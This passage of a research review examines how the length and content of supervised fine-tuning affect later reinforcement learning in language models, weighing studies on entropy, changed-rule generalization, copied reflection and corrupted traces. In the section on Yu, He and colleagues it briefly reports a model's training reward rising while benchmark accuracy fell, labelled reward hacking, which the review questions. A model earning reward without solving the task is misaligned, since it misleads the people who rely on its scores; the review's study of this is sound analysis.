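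The difference is much smaller in the larger evaluation. After RL, the one-epoch model scored 0.597 and the 5.8-epoch model 0.553, a gap equivalent to fewer than two of the 40 tasks. The best duration was 1.9 epochs instead of 1.0. Pass@10 also fell during RL in every Qwen run, and the highest pass@10 in this evaluation, 0.700, came from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint before RL.

GRPO tends to raise pass@1 while lowering pass@10, so a drop in pass@10 alone doesn't mean that RL failed. In the tests during RL, the one-epoch model's pass@1 stayed between 0.276 and 0.335, about twice its level before RL. Aphale and Liu don't report pass@1 after RL for the larger evaluation, so its results can't establish whether any gain in pass@1 was worth the loss in pass@10.

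The two evaluations are also hard to reconcile. In the seed that Aphale and Liu describe step by step, the one-epoch model still scored about 0.78 and the 5.8-epoch model 0.33 in the tests during RL when training ended. Taking 128 samples instead of 20 can't explain the disagreement, since the pass@10 formula is right on average with either number. Aphale and Liu don't explain it either. In both evaluations, 5.8 epochs is the worst starting point for this model, but the margin could be anything from 0.04 to more than 0.3.

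DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B showed no such inversion. In the larger evaluation, pass@10 rose during RL for all four of its checkpoints, by 0.003 to 0.024, and ended between 0.841 and 0.884. The one-epoch checkpoint ended lowest and the 1.9-epoch checkpoint highest. To check whether longer SFT would cause the same problem in DeepSeek, Aphale and Liu extended it to 9.6 epochs. The model's entropy leveled off well above Qwen's lowest value and its pass@1 stayed around 0.42, but they ran no RL from those later checkpoints.

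Aphale and Liu attribute the contrast to a threshold success rate of 0.083, below which most groups of eight carry no signal. DeepSeek started RL at 0.351 or higher, more than four times the threshold. But all the Qwen checkpoints also started above it, at 1.8 to 2.3 times the threshold, and the 5.8-epoch checkpoint started highest. In the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, Aphale and Liu write that the threshold sorts the two models correctly before any RL, but their own numbers don't support that. By their formula, about 19% of the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's groups would carry no signal before RL, against 27% for the one-epoch checkpoint, so Qwen's worst starting point is ranked as its safest. The 5.8-epoch model fell below the threshold only during RL. The two models also differ in size, maker and original training data, any of which could explain the contrast.

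Across Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs, the rank correlation between pass@1 before RL and peak pass@10 during RL was −0.75. (A value of 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order.) For Llama3-8B, Kang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.75 between pass@1 after SFT and pass@1 after RL. Differences in design can explain much of this disagreement. Aphale and Liu only repeated the same 5,000 examples, while Kang and colleagues also varied the number of distinct examples, and more distinct examples can improve a model both before and after RL. A higher SFT score is therefore usually a good sign when it comes from new data, but a doubtful one when it comes from repeating old data.

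### An early warning and two attempted rescues

Aphale and Liu turned their results into a two-stage test. Before RL, it flags a checkpoint if its average entropy is below 0.18. During RL, it flags the run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150, using the lowest reading among five tasks. Stopping a flagged run at step 150 would save 62.5% of the RL compute.

The test misjudges even some of the runs used to set its cutoffs. In the reported seed, the 3.8-epoch checkpoint passes both stages, with an entropy of 0.192 and a drop of 28%, though on average it was the second-worst start. The first stage flags the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which did best in the larger evaluation. On DeepSeek, no checkpoint's average entropy falls below the 0.18 cutoff, but the 5.8-epoch average is 0.185, and the reported spread implies that at least one of its three seeds fell below the cutoff. None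 of the DeepSeek checkpoints got worse on average.

Aphale and Liu credit the test with a gain of 0.090 in pass@10, the difference between the 1.9-epoch and 5.8-epoch models in the larger evaluation. But a developer choosing the checkpoint with the highest entropy would have picked the one-epoch model instead, for a gain of 0.044.

The test may fall short partly because Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the point where an answer begins, without generating any of the answer, so their probe misses how much the model varies its approach later. Entropy before RL correlated with peak pass@10 across the 15 Qwen runs, at +0.69, but so would nearly anything that changes steadily during SFT, because peak pass@10 gets steadily worse with more SFT. The number of epochs, which requires no measurement, ranks the five Qwen averages perfectly.

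They also tried two ways to improve the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's results, with one seed each. One, a KL penalty of strength 0.01, lowered its peak pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461. The same penalty caused a larger drop for the one-epoch checkpoint, from 0.824 to 0.684. They tried no other strength, so a weaker penalty might still help.

The other attempt used label smoothing, which trained the model to spread 10% of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. This raised entropy, but peak pass@10 during RL was 0.214, the lowest of any run. Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary for RL but not sufficient, because smoothing adds probability to useless tokens as well as useful ones.

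That explanation is reasonable in general, but the reported numbers fit it poorly. Before RL, the smoothed model had a pass@1 of 0.600, more than three times that of the unsmoothed checkpoint. Pass@10 can never be lower than pass@1, so the smoothed model's pass@10 must have started at 0.600 or higher. Unless one of the figures is wrong, the model had lost most of its ability by the first test at step 50. A collapse that fast looks more like unstable training than a shortage of useful variety.

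### Tool use and screen navigation

Long SFT can also spoil RL by making it unstable, as happened with the 16-epoch checkpoint in the tool-use experiments. Before RL, this checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the 8-epoch checkpoint, but RL failed on it and not on the 8-epoch one. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to a mismatch between the software that generates the rollouts and the software that calculates the updates. The two give slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL becomes unstable if the difference is large. The difference was about five times as large for the 16-epoch model as for the 8-epoch model.

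Cheng, Zhang and colleagues suspect that by then the model was absorbing noise from its teacher, such as the length of the teacher's answers. They add that the text returned by the Python tool, which the model didn't write, makes the model more likely to produce extremely improbable tokens. This is closer to overfitting than to a loss of exploration, but it harms RL through numerical instability rather than a shortage of correct attempts.

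How much SFT a model can tolerate may therefore depend on how the RL is set up. In the same project, RL collapsed when each batch of rollouts was used for four updates and became stable when each batch was used for one. The 30-billion-parameter model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and stability improved further when the update software reused the sub-networks chosen during the rollout.

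*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) found that much shorter SFT worked best. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model had to navigate between screens in a simulated app, where clickable icons connected the screens in a tree. The researchers trained the model with SFT for one to five epochs, then ran GRPO from each checkpoint. The one-epoch model started RL with a lower reward than the others, but it learned faster and ended with the highest reward. The researchers' explanation is that its outputs were still varied enough for exploration and it had not yet acquired fixed priors about the data.

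This result is suggestive but limited, because the comparison uses rewards during training instead of test scores and the shortest SFT was already one full epoch. Still, it shows that the problem isn't confined to all-or-nothing rewards. In *GUI Exploration Lab*, the model earned separate credit for the type of action, the position of the click, the name of the icon and the format, so a group without a single correct answer could still provide a training signal. Longer SFT led to a worse result even with these rewards, so groups without signal are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

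### When the rules change

All these experiments tested models on tasks much like the ones in training. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) also tested what happens when the rules change. Its main example is a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 5, 4, 10 and 7, it could answer (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test, so a model should do well on the test only if it has learned arithmetic rather than habits specific to the training game.

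The out-of-distribution score of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model peaked at checkpoint 140 of a standard SFT run of 1,100 checkpoints, and that of a Qwen model peaked at checkpoint 120 of 800. The Llama model had mastered the answer format by about checkpoint 50, so Jin and colleagues attribute the gains after that to better arithmetic. After the peak, the out-of-distribution score declined while accuracy under the original rules kept rising. The loss on unseen examples of the original game also kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed a problem.

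Jin and colleagues then started RL from many points along the Llama model's SFT run. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each attempt's reward with a second trained network's estimate instead of a group average. RL improved the out-of-distribution score only when it started between about checkpoint 420 and checkpoint 1,200, and in those runs it slightly reduced accuracy under the original rules. Even then, the score never exceeded the peak that SFT alone had reached at checkpoint 140, so a developer who cared only about the changed rules in this game would have done best to stop SFT at that point and skip RL.

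They think RL can undo the damage because many hands have several correct answers. SFT treats every equation except the one in the example as a mistake, while RL rewards any equation that works.

Jin and colleagues explain these limits by the model's success rate at the start of RL. RL helped when the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems, a range in which right and wrong attempts are both common. The model succeeded too rarely before checkpoint 420 and too often after checkpoint 1,200. They also mention a collapse in entropy from too much SFT, but the high success rate alone could explain the upper limit, since a model that already solves most problems has little to learn from attempting more of them. If so, harder RL problems might make some of the later checkpoints useful again.

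### Why no number of epochs transfers

The starting points that worked best for RL vary widely:

| Experiments | Model | SFT compared | Best start for RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Mistral-NeMo-12B | Up to 8 epochs | 2 epochs |
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Repeated epochs | No SFT |
| Aphale and Liu | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 to 5.8 epochs | 1.0 or 1.9 epochs, depending on the evaluation |
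| Aphale and Liu | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 to 5.8 epochs | 1.9 epochs, by a small margin |
| Cheng, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | 1, 8 and 16 epochs | 8 epochs |
| *GUI Exploration Lab* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 to 5 epochs | 1 epoch |

An epoch is a poor unit of comparison because it depends on the size of the dataset. One epoch in *GUI Exploration Lab* covered about 61,000 examples. The longest SFT run that Aphale and Liu followed with RL lasted 5.8 epochs but covered only 29,000 examples, counting repeats. So the "short" SFT that worked best for screen navigation involved more training examples than the "long" SFT that did worst for coding. Counting examples instead of epochs wouldn't solve the problem either, because learning rate, batch size and trace length also determine how much SFT changes a model. Aphale and Liu trained a set of small added matrices and left most of the original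 weights unchanged, while Jin and colleagues updated every weight.

How long to fine-tune also depends on the starting model. With much the same recipe, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues chose 12 epochs for a 4-billion-parameter model, 8 for the 30-billion-parameter model and 4 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which could already use tools. A model that starts closer to the behavior in the examples apparently needs less time to learn it. They decided when to stop using pass@k and rollout length, and they report RL runs from several checkpoints only for the 30-billion-parameter model, so these choices are not proven to be optimal.

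At the better starting points for RL, the model can already do the task often enough to earn rewards, but its SFT score is often still rising. Mistral-NeMo's SFT score improved until the fourth epoch, but the best starting point for RL was the second. The 30-billion-parameter tool-using model scored higher after 16 epochs of SFT than after 8, and Qwen2.5-Coder's pass@1 was highest at the checkpoint that did worst in RL. Developers who wait for the SFT score to level off before starting RL will often start too late.

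A middling success rate on the RL problems is a reasonable target, but it isn't enough by itself. It fits the card game, where RL worked at success rates from 40% to 80%, and it roughly fits DeepSeek-Coder, which scored between 35% and 41% on the test tasks before RL and wasn't harmed. It would not have helped the tool-using model fine-tuned for 16 epochs, because that model's problem was a mismatch between its rollouts and its updates.

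The best duration also depends on what the developer wants. For Qwen2.5-Coder, 5.8 epochs without RL gave the highest pass@10 in the larger evaluation, while one epoch followed by RL gave a far better pass@1 in the tests during training. In the card game, the Llama model performed best under the changed rules at checkpoint 140, long before it performed best under the rules it had trained on.

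## Experiments on overfitting to patterns in the examples

In Jin and colleagues' card game, longer SFT kept improving the Llama model's performance under the rules it had practiced but worsened it under changed rules. The drop suggests that the model overfit to an artifact in the dataset, but doesn't prove it or identify the artifact. To identify one, researchers have to name the pattern they think the model copied and then test for it, either by predicting the specific mistakes it would cause or by removing it from the examples. Few experiments include such a test. In most, researchers infer from poor performance on other tasks that the model copied something unhelpful.

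The effect of RL on a copied pattern should depend on whether the pattern lowers reward on the RL problems. If it leads to wrong answers there, rollouts without it get higher reward, and RL can weaken the pattern as long as the model sometimes produces such rollouts. If the pattern causes mistakes only after the task changes, rollouts with it get as much reward during training as rollouts without it, so RL may leave it in place or even strengthen it.

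### Changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the card game and paired it with a navigation task, in which the model follows written directions through city streets and identifies landmarks from text or images. During training, the model answers with compass directions such as "northeast". Under the changed rules, it has to answer with turns such as "slightly left", and the prompt explains the new options.

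Chu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then trained one copy further with SFT and another with RL, using equal compute. They also tested changes in appearance, using red cards after training on black ones and other cities after training on New York. The figures below are percentages of correct answers or completed routes, except for navigation with changed rules, where they are percentages of correct single steps.

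| Task and change | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new face-card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game in images, new face-card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new answer words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in images, new answer words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game in images, new card color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
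| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

In every row, more SFT lowered the score and RL raised it. Both copies had already been through SFT, so the table compares two ways of continuing training and doesn't show that SFT is harmful from the start. The gains from RL in the card game with new values were also small, at three or four points, and they depended on the set-up, which let the model see the checker's verdict and revise its answer during RL. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt in the text version, RL improved the changed-rules score by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 when they allowed ten.

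The title's claim that SFT memorizes is mostly an inference from these scores. The 1.3% in the third row is about what we would expect if the model kept answering in compass directions, but accuracy alone can't confirm that this happened. On the image version of the card game, SFT did poorly even under the original rules, ten further runs with other settings didn't fix it, and the model became worse at recognizing the cards as SFT continued. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the reasoning tokens and neglected the tokens that name the cards, because an example contains far more reasoning tokens. This is plausible, since the SFT loss gives every token equal weight, but they left it for others to test.

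SFT was still necessary for RL to work. When Chu and colleagues ran RL directly on the original Llama model in the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer.

Too much SFT caused a different failure. When RL started from a heavily over-trained checkpoint, it could not restore performance under the changed rules, and in the sample failures the model fell back on the training rule. The reward would lead one to expect this, because a model that has memorized the rule earns the same reward as one that reads it in the prompt, as long as every jack in the RL problems counts as 10. The moderately trained checkpoint may have improved because it still read the prompt some of the time.

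### Testing for a memorized rule

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn from SFT. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The examples contained answers without reasoning, and the instructions never varied. In three of the four combinations of model and task, performance under changed instructions rose briefly during SFT and then fell to nearly zero.

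To find out why, Lin and colleagues built "fake" versions of the tasks. The prompt gave new instructions, such as writing 1 for up and 2 for down, but the scoring still accepted only the old words. A model that had lost the ability to plan would fail under either scoring, while a model that ignored the new instructions would do well under the old one. The Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, none with the commands renamed, and 93% in the fake version. So it could still solve the puzzles but ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training. This is much stronger evidence of an artifact than a low score, because the hypothesis predicted exactly which wrong answers the model would give. The exception was the card game, where Qwen kept some ability under new rules (23% to 25% when all face cards counted as 5 or 7) and scored 1% in the fake version.

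Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions during SFT. In Sokoban, each example used four random words as commands and explained them in the prompt. In the card game, the examples assigned several different values to the face cards. They also tried examples with full reasoning traces. The results for Llama in the card game, in percent, were:

| Training | Original rule | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12 and 13 | Fake version |
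|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed prompt | 71 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning traces, fixed prompt | 96 | 91 | 86 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning traces, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 0 |
| Short SFT on reasoning traces, then RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Their results support this for Sokoban, where varied prompts raised Qwen's scores with renamed commands from 0% to between 84% and 92%. But in the card game, Chu and colleagues tested the rule with values of 11, 12 and 13, and on that rule varied prompts alone brought Llama to only 6% and Qwen to 7%. Reasoning traces alone brought both models to 86%.

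The models seem to have had two separate weaknesses. With varied prompts, they stopped ignoring the rule, but without written steps they still couldn't do the arithmetic with numbers they hadn't practiced. A further test by Lin and colleagues supports this. It added number cards from 14 to 19, which involve no new rule for face cards. Models trained on answers with varied prompts solved 3% or 4% of these hands, while models trained on reasoning traces solved 80%. Some of what Chu and colleagues called memorization may therefore have been due to a lack of worked steps in the examples.

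Training on reasoning traces alone did not always prevent overfitting. Llama trained on Sokoban traces with a fixed prompt still succeeded in 32% of the fake puzzles, and it scored between 21% and 43% with renamed commands. Adding varied prompts raised the scores with renamed commands to at least 95%.

Three details of the experiments qualify the claim that SFT can match RL. The reasoning traces came from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so the SFT models learned from solutions that RL had helped to find. Some of the RL models used for comparison were also weak. Llama, for example, solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL. Lin and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best average test score for each method, which would hide any later collapse in performance.

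More importantly for later RL, they started their RL runs after just ten steps of SFT on reasoning traces, not from the models that had memorized the fixed instructions. They identified the artifact convincingly but did not test whether RL removes it. The closest thing to such a test is still Chu and colleagues' experiment, in which RL failed when started from an over-trained checkpoint.

Other replies also focus more on the examples than on SFT as a method. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that performance on other kinds of tasks can dip early in SFT and then recover, so researchers who stop too soon may report a failure that more training would have fixed. Training on checked, long reasoning traces improved performance across subjects, while low-quality solutions broadly hurt it. However, better reasoning came with worse safety behavior.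 *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that a carefully mixed set of examples did much better than examples from a single larger model, and that SFT generalized much better when it used as many correct answers as RL had.

### Copied reflection

Chen and colleagues, who studied vision-language models, blame a different pattern, which they call the "pseudo aha moment". Reasoning models often pause partway through a solution to reconsider, with phrases such as "wait" or "I should check". Researchers call this an "aha moment". In a pseudo aha moment, the model copies the wording of such a pause from its teacher without the reasoning that would make it useful.

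Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for their examples. It works only with text, so GPT-4o first described each image and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from the description. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote the traces to remove signs that DeepSeek-R1 had worked from a description, such as references to a caption, and an automatic check kept only traces with correct answers. Chen and colleagues put the examples with aha moments into the RL set because these seemed harder, and the other 126,000 or so became the SFT set.

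One experiment tested the effect of copied reflection by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 55,000 examples that all contained aha moments. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 31.8 to 21.3. With the same model, the average fell to 21.6 after SFT on 25,000 examples without aha moments, and to 12.7 after SFT on the full set of 126,000 examples. The reflective examples did about as much harm as the non-reflective set, which was less than half their size, and far less than the full set. These results give no sign that reflection made the examples harmful.

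Copied reflection is an even less likely explanation for the damage that remained after RL, because the SFT examples in those runs came from the set without aha moments. The 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model still finished at 19.8, well below the 28.8 it had scored with no extra training. Smaller amounts of SFT hurt too. With the 3-billion-parameter model, 5,000 SFT examples before GRPO lowered the average by 13.5% compared with GRPO alone, and doubling the number of examples recovered only 0.8%. Chen and colleagues did not isolate what in the examples or the training caused the lasting harm.

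They contrast pseudo aha moments with "authentic" ones, which appeared when they trained models using GRPO without SFT. "Authentic" refers only to where the phrases came from, and models that used more of them did not reliably score higher. The phrases may not have originated in RL, since other researchers have seen similar reflection in text-only Qwen models that had not been trained on a reasoning model's traces.

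*OpenVLThinker* (Deng, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of copied reflection more directly by removing reflection from the examples. Its teacher was also a text-only model working from image descriptions, and the teacher's traces were long and repetitive, probably because the descriptions left out details. Repeated expressions of doubt made sense for a teacher without access to the images, but after SFT the student model repeated them even though it could see the images.

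Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different versions of the examples and tested it on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images:

| Examples used for SFT | MathVista score, before RL |
|---|---|
| No SFT | 68.5 |
| Original traces | 48.4 |
| Only traces of up to about 500 words | 55.0 |
| Traces cut at phrases such as "But wait" | 62.5 |

Cutting the traces at these phrases recovered 14.1 of the 20.1 points that SFT on the original traces had cost. Repeated reflection is therefore a likely but unproven cause of much of the harm, because the cut also shortened the examples by removing everything between the phrase and the final answer. Dropping long traces without targeting reflection recovered 6.6 points. Deng and colleagues also limited test answers to 2,048 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from answers that now fit within the limit.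 The student didn't get the habit only from the teacher's phrases, since it still occasionally wrote "But wait" after SFT on examples with every instance removed.

Those scores all come before RL. GRPO then raised the score of the model trained on the trimmed examples from 62.5 to 65.6, still below the original model's 68.5. For a second round, Deng and colleagues went back to the original model and fine-tuned it on 5,000 traces written by the first-round model, which could see the images. It scored 66.1 after SFT and 69.4 after GRPO. Using traces from a model with access to the images may explain the higher scores, but the second round also used fewer examples. Deng and colleagues reported no GRPO run starting from the model trained on the untrimmed examples, so their results don't show whether RL alone would have removed the excess reflection.

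The two projects suggest that "copied reflection" is too broad a label for the problem. Checking and backtracking can be useful, and the experiments on reasoning strategies examine that possibility. But Deng and colleagues' examples contained a particular kind of reflection, in which the teacher kept going over information it didn't have.

### When the same recipe helps

In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result to Chen and colleagues. They compared RL with and without prior SFT on four Qwen vision-language models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL that Chen's group had used. They tested each model with both GRPO and DAPO, a variant that skips groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. SFT improved the final average over four mathematics benchmarks in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain was 7.0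 points, for the weakest model, and the one loss was 0.1 points, for the strongest.

The two results for Qwen2-VL-7B conflict even on the same benchmark, MathVista. SFT before GRPO lowered the model's score from 59.6 to 43.7 in Chen and colleagues' experiments but raised it from 61.9 to 68.7 in Yu, He and colleagues'. The results differed even before RL, since SFT alone hurt the models Chen and colleagues tested but raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average from 39.1 to 47.7 in the later work. The explanation therefore probably lies in the examples or the SFT settings rather than in a general incompatibility between SFT and RL.

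The most obvious difference is the teacher. Yu, He and colleagues took their traces from two larger or newer models in the same Qwen family, both of which could see the images, and kept only those with correct answers. They suggest that examples close to what a model would write anyway disturb its existing abilities less. To test this, they ran SFT on traces from a less closely related source, and accuracy fell further on three tests of general visual understanding. They did not follow this with RL, so the experiment supports their explanation of the damage from SFT but not of the final results. Their RL also ran for longer, with two passes over about 30,000 problems against one pass over about 25,000 in Chen and colleagues' work, which gave it more time to repair any damage.

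The less closely related traces came from *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, a 2025 paper by Jierun Chen and co-workers. According to Yu, He and colleagues, that paper found that SFT did better on difficult tasks but RL alone performed best overall. If the traces matched the model poorly, that could help explain why RL alone came out ahead, though nobody has shown that better-matched traces would have reversed the result.

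Yu, He and colleagues also found that RL can overfit even without SFT. When they trained the strongest model with GRPO alone, its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on two benchmarks leveled off and then fell. Models trained with SFT before RL earned less reward during training but scored as well or better on the benchmarks. The researchers describe the problem as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without solving the task. However, they don't identify any way the model did this, and ordinary overfitting to the RL problems would produce the same curves.

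Yu, He and colleagues' results show that a lower training reward can go with a better model. This weakens Chen and colleagues' inference from lower final rewards to limited exploration, although test scores were also lower in their case.

### Copied expert solutions

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (October 2026) reported the reverse combination, in which SFT led to more training reward but no better test result. They trained Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, a small model from Nvidia, to handle customer service for an airline and a shop. The model had to talk to a simulated customer, use software tools to look things up and change orders, and follow the company's policies. They ran 300 steps of GRPO from three starting points: the original model, one that had learned to reproduce an expert model's solutions, and one that had learned from the expert's criticism.

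For the third model, the small model first attempted the tasks itself. The expert, the larger Gemma 4 31B, then marked each incorrect action, explained what was wrong and wrote a correction. SFT kept the mistake in the prompt and trained the model to produce the explanation and the correction. It also trained the model, with a lower weight, to repeat its own correct actions.

Before RL, the original model succeeded on 47.8% of held-out tasks, the model that copied expert solutions on 53.3%, and the model trained on criticism on 60.3%. During RL, the model that copied expert solutions earned more reward than the original model, but its success on held-out tasks fell back to the original model's level. The model trained on criticism finished about five points ahead of both. It matched the best held-out result of RL from the original model after about 60 steps.

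Zeng and colleagues hypothesize that SFT on expert solutions taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, and that RL on the same tasks amplified them. This would be a clear case of RL strengthening an artifact, and it fits the idea that RL does not remove a habit that earns reward in training. But they infer the patterns from the gap between training and held-out results, and don't identify a specific pattern or show that one became more common during RL.

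Practice on the same tasks can't be the whole explanation. The model trained on criticism had also practiced on those tasks, with help from an expert that had the reference solutions, and it still did better on new ones. It had learned largely from its own attempts, so its examples may have suited it better, as Yu, He and colleagues suggest for their traces. The evidence is also limited to one model and one benchmark. With 60 held-out tasks, a lead of five points amounts to about three tasks.

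The same paper identifies a copied pattern more clearly in an SFT-only experiment on WebShop, a simulated online store. SFT on the expert's solutions lowered the success rates of three small models from 24–43% to 15–19%, even though the expert succeeded 53% of the time. Zeng and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models kept searching for new products until they ran out of turns, without ever buying anything. They had copied the expert's searching but had not learned when to stop. RL might well correct this, because a model that never buys anything earns no reward, but it would need some rollouts that end in a correct purchase.

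### Recovery from corrupted traces

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (November 2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai created the unwanted patterns themselves, so they knew exactly what their models had copied. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They first studied wrong answers from a trial RL run and found six common kinds of error: making an arithmetic mistake, introducing a random number, using the wrong operation, using a number from the problem in the wrong place, adding an unnecessary step and leaving out a necessary one.

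A program then inserted one of these errors into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated everything that followed. Misra and colleagues made some examples with wrong reasoning and a wrong final answer, some with only the reasoning wrong, and some with only the answer wrong. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples. Including one uncorrupted set for comparison, they had 361 versions of the SFT data, and they ran GRPO on correct GSM8K problems after fine-tuning on each version. They scored the models by pass@2.

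After SFT alone, the average score fell steadily from 43.6% with no corruption to 13.8% with every example corrupted. After GRPO, it was about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst of the 360 corrupted versions finished only 1.8 points below the uncorrupted one. Before GRPO, the largest gap had been 43.6 points, so at least one model started RL with a score of nearly zero.

Recovery from such a low start is consistent with the formulas for groups without signal because the runs were long. A score of 0.04% with two attempts implies a success rate of about 0.02% per attempt. Even if that rate had been the same on every problem and never improved, about 64 of the 40,000 groups of eight in a GRPO run would have contained a correct answer. Each success also makes further successes more likely.

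The kind of corruption probably also helped RL repair the model. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer did the most damage during SFT, but it should be among the easiest faults to fix, because the model already writes the right solution and only has to change the last line. The RL problems also came from the same collection as the SFT examples, so the reward directly penalized all the errors the model had learned.

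Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores before and after RL across the 361 versions, and they suggest that developers may not need to filter out every faulty trace. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final scores were so close together that there was little variation to predict. Still, the recovery is a strong result for this model and these problems.

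However, GRPO did not bring these models up to the best score in the project. Misra and colleagues also tried SFT sets of 8 to 256 examples that taught only the layout of an answer. Each example was a simple sum worked out in a single line, and in half of the sets the sums were wrong. All but one of these sets led to higher scores after GRPO than any of the 361 versions of the GSM8K data. SFT on eight incorrect sums led to a score of 69.3% after GRPO, compared with 60.7% for full SFT on correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% for no SFT.

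The corrupted examples did little lasting harm compared with correct ones, but SFT on full solutions, correct or not, seems to have lowered the score by about nine points compared with SFT that taught only the layout. Misra and colleagues suspect that detailed solutions and a larger amount of SFT limited exploration, but they didn't separate the two or measure how varied the rollouts were. SFT on eight ordinary GSM8K solutions would have helped show whether the content or the amount was responsible. It is also unclear why eight correct sums were an exception, leading to only 60.9% even though they taught the same layout as the eight incorrect ones. With sets this small, results may vary a lot from run to run.

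Every corrupted trace also kept the original layout, with its reasoning and final answer in the expected places. This mattered because the scoring accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and the model trained without SFT had trouble formatting its answers. When it had 32 attempts per problem instead of two, it solved 80.1%, within ten points of the other models, so much of its low score reflected unreliable answers rather than a complete inability to solve the problems. If SFT had taught a layout that the scoring didn't accept, RL might have recovered far less, because even correct reasoning would have received no reward.

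## Experiments that vary the reasoning strategies shown

RL can more easily suppress a bad strategy that SFT taught than add a good one that SFT left out. It can penalize a bad strategy, as it did with Misra and colleagues' corrupted solutions, but it can't strengthen a strategy that is missing from the rollouts, as in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' theorem.

It seems to follow that SFT examples should show varied strategies, but researchers use "variety" in three senses. Variety across problems means that different examples teach different skills or methods. Variety across attempts means that a model solves the same problem in different ways when it tries repeatedly. Variety within a trace means that a single written solution shows an approach, the discovery that it fails and a switch to another. A model can have one kind of variety without the others. For example, a model that always tries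 the same three methods in the same order has variety within each trace but not across attempts.

The three kinds of variety also affect RL differently. Variety within a trace makes a rollout more likely to succeed. Variety across attempts makes a group of rollouts more likely to contain both right and wrong answers. Variety across problems affects how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

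### One puzzle, two ways to solve it

Many of these experiments use Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, the player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) report in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* that a game with four numbers has 1,152 possible sequences of operations.

Suppose a model must make 32 from 30, 25, 3 and 4. A model that reasons without backtracking might compute 30 + 25 − 3 × 4, get 43 and submit that wrong answer, so nothing in the rollout is worth reinforcing. A model that backtracks can start with the same mistake and still succeed. Because 43 is too high, it returns to the point where it added 25 and subtracts instead to get 5. It then tries 5 + 3 × 4, but the result, 17, is too low, so it goes back to the 5, adds 3 to get 8, and multiplies by 4 to reach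 32.

Suppose each try has a 2% chance of being right. Four rollouts with one try each will include a success about 8% of the time. If each rollout makes ten independent tries, that rises to 55%. When one of these longer rollouts succeeds, RL reinforces its checking and backtracking along with the answer, whereas a lucky guess made without them reinforces only guessing.

### Two models and four behaviors

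In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same RL setup: 250 steps of PPO on Countdown, with four rollouts per puzzle. Both began with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and its accuracy climbed. It finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

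To explain the difference, the researchers looked for four behaviors in the models' reasoning:

- Verification is checking a result, such as comparing 43 with the target.
- Backtracking is abandoning a failed approach and returning to an earlier point.
- Subgoal setting is choosing an intermediate target, such as making 8 first.
- Backward chaining is reasoning from the goal, for example by noticing that 32 is 8 × 4 and then looking for a way to make 8.

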